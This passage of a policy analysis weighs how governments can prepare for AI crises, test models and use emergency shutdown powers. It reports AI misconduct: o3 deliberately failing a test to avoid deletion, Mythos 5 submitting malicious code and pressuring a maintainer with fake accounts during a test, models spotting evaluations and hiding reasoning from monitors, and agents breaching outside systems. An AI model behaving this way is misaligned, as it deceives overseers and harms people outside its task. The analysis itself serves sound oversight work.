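Mengesha and colleagues define a capability as an action and a target, such as containing a model that is already in public use. For each scenario, they judged whether the capability would be needed, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then scored its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3. Five decision rules turn these ratings into priorities, by counting the scenarios in which a capability passes a test:

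| Rule | Test in each scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | Changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | Helps at least partly, and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | Helps at least partly, and nothing could replace it |
| Worst-case | Passes the load-bearing test in a scenario that threatens human existence |

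The first rule is looser than the name "no-regret" suggests, because it allows side effects that are significant but not severe. A no-regret capability should help in many possible futures and do little harm in the others, and the do-no-harm rule is closer to that meaning.

### What the pilot found

Two forms of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under most of the rules. A government could therefore start on them before its ministers agree how much risk to accept.

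The decisive-only rule gave a very different result. Mobilising institutions passed in only one of the 28 scenarios (4%), since coordination helps in many crises but seldom ends them. Containing models in public use passed in nine (32%), the highest share.

Loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities that the researchers rated, with no substitute for any of them. To see why that matters for a budget, suppose that each necessary capability works 90% of the time and that failures are independent:

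12 necessary capabilities: 0.9¹² ≈ 28% chance that the whole response works

3 necessary capabilities: 0.9³ ≈ 73%

A government that funded six of the 12 capabilities might get almost no benefit in such a crisis. Biological scenarios had far fewer indispensable capabilities, so partial funding would be less likely to be wasted.

The pilot also suggests what a government has to build in advance. Mengesha and colleagues measured the gap between how often a capability was needed and how often a government could improvise it. The gap was 62 percentage points for loss of control and 57 for concentration of power, but only 38 for biological threats and 36 for cyberattacks, where existing agencies could do some of the work.

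These results are weak evidence for any exact ranking. The researchers rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, at most twice each, and did the rating themselves. Changing a single judgement can move a capability's score by almost four percentage points, which is the entire decisive-only score for mobilising institutions. To rate every capability in every scenario, one person would have to consider 1,820 combinations, and Mengesha and colleagues say expert time is the main obstacle to a full version.

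The rating instructions may also explain some of coordination's lead. Raters assumed that anything a capability depends on was missing, but that whatever takes over from it was in place. Coordination usually comes before containment, so they would have judged coordination as if the government could already contain the incident, and containment as if nobody had organised the response.

The method does not avoid probabilities completely either, because it gives every scenario the same weight. Adding five more cyberattacks to the library would therefore make cyber skills look more valuable. Where several scenarios fitted the same combination, the researchers preferred the more severe. The method also leaves out the cost of each capability, so it cannot be used to set a budget.

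Even so, the results and costs suggest that a government should first settle who leads and whom to call. It should then choose one serious scenario, such as a model copying itself onto rented computers, and fund every missing step in the response to it. This is better than funding part of the response to several scenarios, because the missing steps could make the rest useless. The plan should also include legal authority to contain the incident, since specialists without it may have to wait.

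The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, which is an argument for spending the next pound on prevention instead. But it also made society's resilience a separate research priority this year in response to the growing number of incidents.

### Why Britain's risk assessment can miss AI crises

The two-year horizon of Britain's National Security Risk Assessment keeps officials from relying on distant forecasts, but some capabilities take almost that long to build. If hiring and vetting a response team takes 18 months, and a threat enters the assessment two years before it arrives, ministers have six months to approve and fund the team, or less if AI progresses faster than the assessors expected.

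The assessment also has a probability floor of once in 100,000 years, and assessors need an estimate before they can say whether a risk is above it. The two forecasting-tournament estimates for an AI catastrophe are about 30 and 160 times the floor. But assessors can still overlook a large danger by dividing it into narrow scenarios. A thousand separate scenarios, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 200,000, would all fall below the floor, although their combined yearly chance would be about 1 in 200.

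Another obstacle, according to Mengesha and colleagues, is that Britain's risk register treats AI as a chronic risk (a continuing pressure) rather than a possible sudden emergency. They consider the National Capabilities Assessment, a separate review of 23 government response capabilities, the only current way to plan for a sudden AI crisis. No department is responsible for working out what such a crisis would require.

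The UK Government Office for Science has published five possible AI futures for testing policies, as Aldane (2026) reported in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. Mengesha and colleagues found that every crisis in their library could happen in at least two of these futures, but only about 14% could happen in the one called "Slow Burn". Some of the preparation would therefore go unused if AI advanced slowly, which is another reason to start with capabilities that are also useful in ordinary emergencies.

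### What Britain has built so far

On 12 October 2026 the British government announced a specialist capability for major incidents involving agentic AI, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office warned that such incidents could move faster and spread wider than the incidents governments are designed to handle. The capability would have to establish what had gone wrong, contain it and support the people affected.

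The unit was still mostly a plan. Narayan (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament the same day, that the government was "taking the first steps" and developing its plans with the NCSC, the digital department and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The Institute has more than 100 technical specialists, so the unit would not have to hire all its expertise. But if the two shared staff, a serious incident could take testers away from testing just when a dangerous new model needed checking.

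The government does not seem to have published the unit's cost. The autumn Budget included £120 million for the AI Security Institute (Ingham, 2026, *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*) and £130 million for AI cyber defence (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package*). Either sum might pay for some of the unit's work, but neither is the unit's budget.

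A hypothetical team of 50 specialists, at £150,000 each including overheads, would cost £7.5 million a year. If the team reduced the loss from a £50 billion incident by 10%, it would break even at a yearly incident probability of 0.15%. If it reduced the loss by only 1%, the break-even probability would be 1.5%. This is still below the 2% in the opening example, although a team that small could probably handle only one major incident at a time.

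The government is also considering how organisations should report near misses. These reports could reveal weak points before anyone suffers serious harm, and would give the unit more cases to learn from. But the Bill may not apply to the government's own services. Shortly after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that the prime minister suspected AI tools had enabled, the Prime Minister's Office promised only to review whether the Bill should cover them.

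### How to judge a response unit before a crisis

The first measure should be how long the unit takes to learn of an incident after it starts. OpenAI took 11 days to notice its models' breach of Hugging Face. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks says another OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian Medicare portal took months to come to light (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). A 24-hour reporting deadline does not help until someone notices the incident, so Baker wants companies to monitor their agents as they run. Her employer has a commercial interest in security, but the Medicare case supports her argument.

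The second measure is the time from the first credible alert to a decision by someone with authority to act. Assessors should record it separately from the first, because better monitoring would shorten the first delay and clearer responsibilities would shorten the second. Assessors should also check whether the decision was right, since a unit that orders a shutdown after every alert would score well on speed even when the shutdown was unnecessary.

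Unannounced exercises can test both. In a planned exercise, participants know when to be at their desks and may have read the plan the day before. A surprise call at three in the morning would show whether the duty officer answers, whether the cloud company believes the caller is a government official, and how long it takes to reach someone who can isolate a system. Some alerts should be false, so that the unit also practises deciding not to act.

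Completed fixes matter more than the number of exercises, as Exercise Cygnus showed when its lessons were not fully acted on. Each weakness an exercise finds should have an owner and a deadline, and a later surprise exercise should check that the fix works. The government already tracks how long it takes to fix known weaknesses in its computer systems. Muncaster reports Narayan's statement that a central monitoring service had helped cut that time from 50 days to eight. Narayan told Parliament that two AI pilots had found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities, but that figure is less informative because it does not show how serious they were.

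Ordinary cyber incidents would provide much more evidence than exercises. The NCSC handles about four nationally significant incidents a week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026), or roughly 200 a year. If the AI unit joined one in ten, it would have about 60 real cases in three years, compared with 12 exercises if it held one every three months. Suppose it met its deadline every time. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be:

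after 12 exercises: 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 22%

after 60 incidents: 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 5%

Responding to cyberattacks would give the unit real practice and make it useful even if no severe AI incident ever happened. But most cyberattacks would not test its ability to diagnose a misbehaving model or find hidden copies of one, so it would still need exercises for those tasks. Routine work could also crowd out preparation for rarer crises. Limiting how much of the unit's time other agencies can use would reduce that risk.

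How much exercises improve real responses remains uncertain. CNAS recommends holding them regularly with companies and non-profits, and they can clearly expose gaps, as Cygnus did. Countries' exercise scores were only very weakly linked to their COVID-19 deaths, which is not encouraging. But those scores recorded whether an exercise had taken place, not whether anyone acted on the results, so they may not reflect the value of exercises that lead countries to fix the gaps they find.

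A government could produce better evidence itself by randomly assigning half its departments to rehearse an AI incident in spring and the other half in autumn, then giving all of them a surprise test in summer. If the spring group isolated the affected system several hours sooner, officials could use the measured difference to estimate avoided losses. The test would not prove that departments would save as much time in a real crisis, but it would cost little more than the exercises themselves.

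## What is it worth for a government to test AI models itself?

A government's test of an AI model is worth what it saves by changing someone's decision. In the simple example below, testing one possibly dangerous model before release is worth £68.5 million. The value falls quickly if dangerous models can pass the test, and to zero if nobody can act on the result. Both problems are real, because AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and the British and American testing bodies depend on AI companies for access.

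### How a test saves money

Economists call this saving the value of information:

value of a test = expected cost of the best decision without the test − expected cost when decisions follow its results

Suppose a company is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing £10 billion of harm. A delay would remove the danger but cost £200 million. Releasing the model has an expected loss of £100 million (1% of £10 billion), which is half the cost of a delay. Without a test, then, the best choice is to release it.

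Now suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. Officials delay every model that the test flags and let the others through:

dangerous models flagged: 1% × 80% = 0.8%

safe models flagged: 99% × 5% = 4.95%

cost of delays: 5.75% × £200 million = £11.5 million

harm from dangerous models that pass: 0.2% × £10 billion = £20 million

total: £31.5 million

The test cuts the expected cost from £100 million to £31.5 million, so it is worth £68.5 million, before subtracting what it costs to run. About six in seven flagged models are safe. Officials should still delay every flagged model, because each has a 14% chance of causing £10 billion of harm, an expected loss of about £1.4 billion. But a minister may find that hard to believe after several false alarms.

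The test is worth about £29 million if it catches only 40% of dangerous models. Even an accurate test is worth nothing if nobody can act on the result, because the company releases the model either way.

The value also depends on how dangerous officials think the model is before they test it.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Best choice without a test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Release | £0 |
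| 1% | Release | £68.5 million |
| 2% | Either | £147 million |
| 3% | Delay | £125.5 million |
| 10% | Delay | £0 |

The test is worth something if officials put the chance that a model is dangerous between about 0.13% and 8.8%, so two officials whose estimates differ by a factor of 50 could both have good reason to want it. At 3%, for example, the test saves money by letting safe models out sooner. At 0.1%, officials should release the model even if the test flags it, because nearly all flags would be false. At 10%, they should delay the model even if it passes, because the test misses too many dangerous models.

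### Who tests models, and with what money

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested more than 30 advanced models in its first two years, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the institute will use the extra £120 million from the October Budget to test new systems and develop technical standards. AISI's access to models before release is less secure than its funding. Narayan told Parliament in October that the government had spent several weeks working with AI companies and the American government to keep that access, and that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

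Suppose a testing body costs £60 million a year and tests 15 models, or £4 million each. If every model were like the one in the example, the body would repay its cost if people acted on only 6% of its warnings. But 15 such models would mean an expected loss of £1.5 billion a year, and that estimate may be far too high. If only one of the 15 posed that danger and the rest were plainly harmless, people would have to act on 88% of warnings about models like it for the body to repay its cost.

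The planned AI Biosecurity Lab will be an independent non-profit that uses AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. The companies' share is mostly computing power, credits for using their own models and technical support, so the lab cannot spend it on whatever it needs most. A treasury should value the lab mainly as pandemic preparedness, because it will reduce losses by shortening outbreaks rather than by finding dangerous models.

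The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts CAISI's 2026 budget at about $15 million, from a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Most other funding proposals are much lower, including those in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

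| Budget for the American centre | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Funding in 2026 | 15 |
| House bill, for 2027 to 2032 | 20 |
| IFP's limited version | 26 |
| Administration's request for 2027 | 27 |
| IFP's fully equipped version | 84 |
| Amendment to the House bill, offered and withdrawn | 100 |

Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill and offered the amendment, called $20 million insufficient but acknowledged that nobody could yet know the right amount. IFP's figure doesn't settle the question, because IFP estimated what the work would cost, not what it would save. The main proposals for pandemic preparedness since 2020 have the same weakness.

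The $84 million may also be too low. IFP sets computing power at 8% of staff and overhead costs, which works out to less than $6 million a year. But AISI has found that giving AI agents more computing power in a test changes how capable they appear. IFP also assumes that a finished test can run for many years before it needs major updates, which seems unlikely when the models change every few months.

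The American centre's position was weak in late 2026. Congress had not settled its 2027 budget, and temporary government funding was due to run out on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The centre also had problems that more money would not solve. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) said in November. Officials at the centre, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

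The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal position. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it, or appoint outside experts to do so. Its enforcement powers began in August 2026. It relies partly on contractors, and in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with testing for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. So far it has published much less about its own tests than AISI has.

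### What the tests have found, and what changed

Government testers have repeatedly got past the safeguards that companies build into their models. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) reports that in November 2024 the American institute used publicly known "jailbreaks" (techniques for overriding safeguards) to get answers that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have refused. A year later, MLex reported, every model AISI had tested was still vulnerable to jailbreaks. The models also far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of chemistry and biology.

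Some test findings are useful for planning even if they don't affect any model's release. AISI found in 2026 that leading open models, which anyone can download, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A hospital's security team can expect roughly half a year between the first closed model with a new hacking skill and an open model with the same skill, which criminals can run without the developer's supervision.

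Fewer findings are known to have changed a company's decision. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. A repair like this is much better value than a delay. In the example, if the company could fix a flagged fault for £5 million instead of delaying release at a cost of £200 million, the test would be worth almost £80 million. There seems to be no public case of a government's own test stopping or delaying a release, though companies may have changed their plans privately.

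Results also have to reach the officials who need them. Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, in spring 2026, and the White House then hurriedly set up a task force. IFP reports that the agency that defends America's critical infrastructure still had no access to the model weeks later.

### Why a dangerous model might pass

The calculation assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes growing evidence against this. In AISI's tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. In another experiment, OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test whose materials included a hidden note stating that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the right answers and then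 deliberately submitted a failing score.

A model that recognises a test may not hide anything from it, so the 80% recognition figure does not show how many dangerous models would pass. But if half the dangerous models that a test would otherwise catch hid the danger, the catch rate would fall from 80% to 40%, and the value of the test would fall from £68.5 million to about £29 million.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. This is reassuring only if the models would behave the same way in a real job. AISI has made its simulations more realistic, and models can no longer reliably tell ordinary tasks in its test set-up from real use. When asked, though, they can still identify the tests of their behaviour,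 apparently because the tasks themselves are recognisable as tests.

Testers have often caught models hiding their abilities by reading the reasoning that the models write down as they work, but this check is getting weaker. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in December that many of the properties that allow people or other AI systems to catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. A government that calculated the value of its tests a year ago should probably lower the figure unless its methods have improved as quickly as these checks have weakened.

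Tests can also overstate what a model can do. AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, and a model that reaches the answer by cheating may look more skilled than it is. Overstated results could lead to needless delays.

Nobody knows the true catch rate, because nobody has a collection of models known to be dangerous. The nearest substitute is an auditing game, in which one team secretly trains some models to underperform and another tries to find them. AISI has compared ten detection methods this way. A testing body could run such games every year and publish the share of planted models it caught. A treasury would learn more from that share than from the number of models tested. The share would probably still overstate the catch rate for real models, which might hide their abilities in ways the first team had not thought of.

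### When the test itself causes an incident

In its hacking tests, AISI gives models internet access and switches off some safety filters to find out what a criminal could do with the models. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that in 10 of 122 runs of one test, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case it describes, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no real-world harm.

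The expected cost of such accidents should be subtracted from the value of testing. If each test had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing £1 billion of damage, its value would fall by only £1 million. Lost testing time may reduce the value more. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and was able to resume most of its work about two months later, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring.

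The incident also provided evidence about how to read test results. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but this does not establish that it would behave better outside a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran the situation in simulations and found that the model's justifications for this belief were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning describes the scene as a simulation. Testers who dismissed these cases would lower their catch rate.

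### Public or private testers?

AI companies already test their own models, and private firms increasingly build tests for governments. In October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, a test for chemical risks that it developed with the American centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). IFP wants a much larger public centre, but it accepts that industry already tests general abilities very well, and it assigns few public staff to that work.

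A government test is worth only what it adds to the tests that would happen anyway. Suppose the company in the example has already run a test with an 80% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, and would have delayed the model if the model had failed. Once the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous is about 0.2%. A second test, equally accurate and with unrelated errors, is then worth only about £7 million. If the second test misses the same dangerous models as the first, it is worth nothing. Public testers should therefore concentrate on tests that companies cannot run, such as those that depend on secret knowledge of weapons, rather than repeat what companies already do well.

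This assumes that the company acts on its own result. Suppose it would bear the whole £200 million cost of a delay but only a tenth of the £10 billion of harm. After a failed test, releasing the model would cost the company an expected £139 million, which is less than the cost of a delay, so it would release the model anyway. The company's test would then be worth nothing to the public, and a government test would be worth up to the full £68.5 million. But the government would need a way to make the company respond, such as publishing the result or having the power to delay the release.

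Independent private testers avoid some of this conflict, although those that depend on AI companies for contracts or access have a reason not to offend them. Public ownership does not guarantee independence or access either. The White House's involvement in the American centre, CAISI, shows the limits of its independence, and O'Brien lists CAISI alongside the private testers Apollo Research and METR as lacking the time and model access to test advanced models rigorously.

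A public body has the advantage of being neutral when it compares developers' products. Since 2017 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested face-recognition software that developers submit voluntarily, and ranked it by how accurately it identifies people of different sexes, ages and races. Brookings offers this as a template for AI testing, because buyers can use the rankings to compare products.

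The best arrangement is probably a permanent public team that runs the most sensitive tests and buys many of the rest. Even a government that bought every test would need some experts of its own to tell good tests from bad ones.

### What disease surveillance adds

Disease surveillance also produces information that has value only if someone acts on it, and economists have estimated the value of some of it. PulseNet is an American network of laboratories that compare the genetic fingerprints of bacteria from people with food poisoning. If patients in several states have the same strain, they probably ate the same product, and officials can trace it and have it recalled.

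In *An Economic Evaluation of PulseNet*, Scharff and colleagues (2016) estimated that the network cost public health agencies $7.3 million a year, while faster recalls saved $37 million a year in medical costs and lost work, about five times the cost. They estimated that preventing illnesses saved a further $507 million a year, and attributed this mainly to food companies taking more care once investigators could trace outbreaks to them. This larger figure is less certain because food-safety rules and practices were also changing during the study period.

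AI testing is harder to evaluate than food poisoning surveillance. Food poisoning makes many thousands of people ill every year, so researchers can see whether cases fall as surveillance improves. Unlike bacteria, an AI model may also behave differently when it is being tested. PulseNet finds harm that has already begun, so it is more like AI incident reporting than testing before release.

The effect on companies may still carry over. An AI company that expects a government to find and publish a weakness has a reason to fix it first, and that benefit would not appear in any count of delayed releases. The benefit depends on companies expecting publication, so the American centre may have lost much of it when it stopped publishing its research.

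## What are emergency powers over AI worth, and what do they cost?

An emergency power costs little until officials use it. If a three-day halt to an AI service would cost £3 billion and avert £30 billion of damage in a real emergency, officials should order it once they see more than a 10% chance that the emergency is real. The power is worth much less if companies would stop anyway, if the order would not stop the AI, or if officials use it without good reason. Most of the AI shutdown powers under discussion in late 2026 are still proposals, and few of them define an emergency or limit how long an order can last.

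### When to order a halt

The public bears the cost of a halt whether or not the threat is real, but the halt averts damage only if it is. Let p be the chance that the threat is real, C the cost of the halt and A the loss it would avert:

act if p × A > C

threshold = C ÷ A = £3 billion ÷ £30 billion = 10%

This threshold applies after an alarm, when officials have some evidence and have to decide what to do. It is not a yearly probability like the break-even figure for a programme.

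As with delaying models that fail a test, a halt can be justified even if most alarms are false. When the chance of disaster is 15%, each halt saves a net £1.5 billion on average. A law that allowed a halt only when disaster was more likely than not would block every justified halt where the chance is between 10% and 50%. At a 40% chance, blocking a halt would lose £9 billion on average.

Sometimes it is better to wait. Suppose there is a 15% chance that the threat is real, and one more day of investigation would settle the question. If a halt a day later would still avert £20 billion in losses, waiting is worth 15% × (£20 billion − £3 billion), or £2.55 billion, compared with £1.5 billion from acting at once. If the later halt would avert less than £13 billion, officials should act immediately.

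The £3 billion figure is hypothetical but plausible. Parametrix, which insures against cloud failures, estimated that the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses. It expected insurance to cover only 10–20% of that. A halt could also cause deaths if hospitals relied on the model. 100 deaths would add about £0.2 billion to the cost at the British value of a statistical life.

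### What the power adds

If a developer would bear £1 billion of the cost of the halt but only £3 billion of the £30 billion loss, it would stop the service voluntarily only when the chance of disaster exceeded 33%. A legal power is most useful when the chance is between 10% and 33%, because the public would then gain from a halt that the developer has a financial reason to refuse. California's proposed power is aimed at such cases. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that it would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong.

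A company might still stop voluntarily to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits. If an alarm with a 15% chance of being real arrived once every ten years, halts would be worth £150 million a year. If companies would have stopped anyway in four cases out of five, the emergency power would add only £30 million a year. One pointless halt per century, costing £3 billion, would cancel that gain.

The power is therefore worth having only if officials rarely misuse it, and the record of similar powers is discouraging. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, many of them during protests, conflicts or school exams. Most democracies have a much better record than the countries with the most shutdowns, but a law passed by a careful government can also be used by later governments that may be less careful.

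### Powers already in law

Some governments can already restrict an AI service, mostly under laws written for other purposes. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The regulations must be urgent and proportionate, and existing law must be inadequate. They lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. Ministers did not use these powers even during COVID-19. They could probably use them to halt a model running in a British data centre, but the powers would be much less useful against one in the United States.

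Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses. This power is closer to a product recall than to an emergency order, because officials would normally gather evidence and hear from the company first.

China has the most developed emergency framework on paper. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the dangers to monitor and prevent, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Guidelines issued that September sort AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend steps for companies to take in each phase from preparation to recovery. The guidelines are not binding, and most Chinese AI rules deal with content and ordinary security rather than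 catastrophes. The strongest power is in the Cybersecurity Law, which lets the State Council, China's cabinet, approve temporary limits on network communications in a particular area during a major security incident.

California law requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents but does not give the state a shutdown power. Developers must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal database. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

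### Powers still under discussion

Newsom changed course after the breaches of summer 2026. In September, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) directed officials to study a "kill switch" for the most advanced models, with independent experts continually checking that it works. The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require companies to develop verified procedures for carrying one out, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The announcement does not define an emergency, limit the length of an order or provide for appeals, though legislators could still add all three. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that Governor-elect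 Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

The most detailed American proposal is a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to suspend accounts, cut off users or shut a model down, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that one of these incidents had occurred outside structured testing:

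- someone or something interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the model down;
- the model did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million of damage;
- the model hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- the model pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended.

This trigger is too narrow because the Secretary could not act on strong evidence that an incident was about to happen, although an article on Rep. Lieu's website describes the bill as covering imminent events. It is also too broad, because a coding assistant that ignored an instruction and hid that it had done so might meet the last two tests. The bill requires any order to be proportionate, which should prevent a national shutdown over a minor incident such as a deleted file, but the Secretary would judge what is proportionate.

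The bill might not cover the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill exempts testing and covers systems offered to others, while OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming, the main kind of exempt test, as taking place in a controlled environment, which the models had left, but a court might need weeks to settle the point.

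The deadlines also suit an investigation better than an emergency. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the Secretary would have five days to reply. The order would stay in force in the meantime, so a three-day halt could easily end before the reply. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the bill provides no compensation, so the company might not recover its losses even if it won. The bill also sets no expiry date for an order.

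Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. A company with annual revenue above $7.3 billion takes in more than that each day, so the largest AI companies could find it cheaper to pay than to comply. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, which is probably the more serious threat.

| | Status | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
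| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Law | Threat of serious damage | Ministers | 30 days, or 7 without Parliament's approval | Parliament and courts |
| EU AI Act | Law | Breach of the rules or a serious systemic risk | European Commission | None fixed | EU courts |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Law | Major security incident | State Council | "Temporary" | None specified |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in committee | Listed incident that has already occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | None | Secretary, then appeals court |
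| California's recommendations | Proposal | "Emergency", not defined | The state | None announced | None announced |

Representative Ted Lieu, who introduced the bill with Nathaniel Moran in July, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, but it was still in committee in late November. Three other members of Congress published an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November, which includes emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that officials must use judgement to apply such phrases, which don't specify what evidence would be enough. The experts Romanosky and colleagues consulted in early 2025 thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years, but that was before the breaches.

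Members of Britain's House of Lords called in September for emergency powers such as a kill switch, according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026). A proposed amendment described by TechRound would let the government order data centres to shut down. Operators would need systems that could carry out such an order and would have to take part in exercises. They would get notice where possible and could challenge a decision in the High Court.

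According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government's own amendment, tabled on 19 October, is meant to help it find out how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring, with detailed rules to follow. Smith (2026), in a critical account titled *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that a new clause in the same Bill would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. These powers could improve the evidence for a halt, but ministers would still need separate authority to order one.

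### The swine flu campaign of 1976

One well-documented false alarm comes from public health. In early 1976 a new swine influenza virus infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. Some experts feared a repeat of 1918. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a campaign to vaccinate every American, and Congress provided $135 million. Vaccination began in October and reached more than 40 million people, but the virus never spread beyond the base. The government stopped the campaign in December after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. Researchers later estimated about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or more than 400 cases, some of them fatal.

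The outcome alone does not prove that Ford was wrong. A pandemic like that of 1918 could have killed hundreds of thousands of Americans, so even a small chance of one could have justified buying the vaccine. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the episode for the government in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), criticised officials for combining two choices, whether to make the vaccine and whether to give it to everyone, and for not agreeing what evidence would make them reconsider. One adviser, Russell Alexander, had raised the possibility of stockpiling the vaccine until the virus reappeared.

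Stockpiling the vaccine would have let health workers vaccinate people later if needed. Once the vaccine was in storage, waiting would have done little harm unless the virus returned, whereas each million injections caused about ten cases of paralysis. But influenza might have spread across the country before health workers could vaccinate enough people, so the right choice depended on how quickly they could do it.

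The campaign also shows why compensation should be settled early. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine makers, and the programme stalled until August, when Congress made the federal government liable for injuries. Vaccination was voluntary, so the episode is evidence about false alarms but not about compulsory powers.

### Did wider powers save lives?

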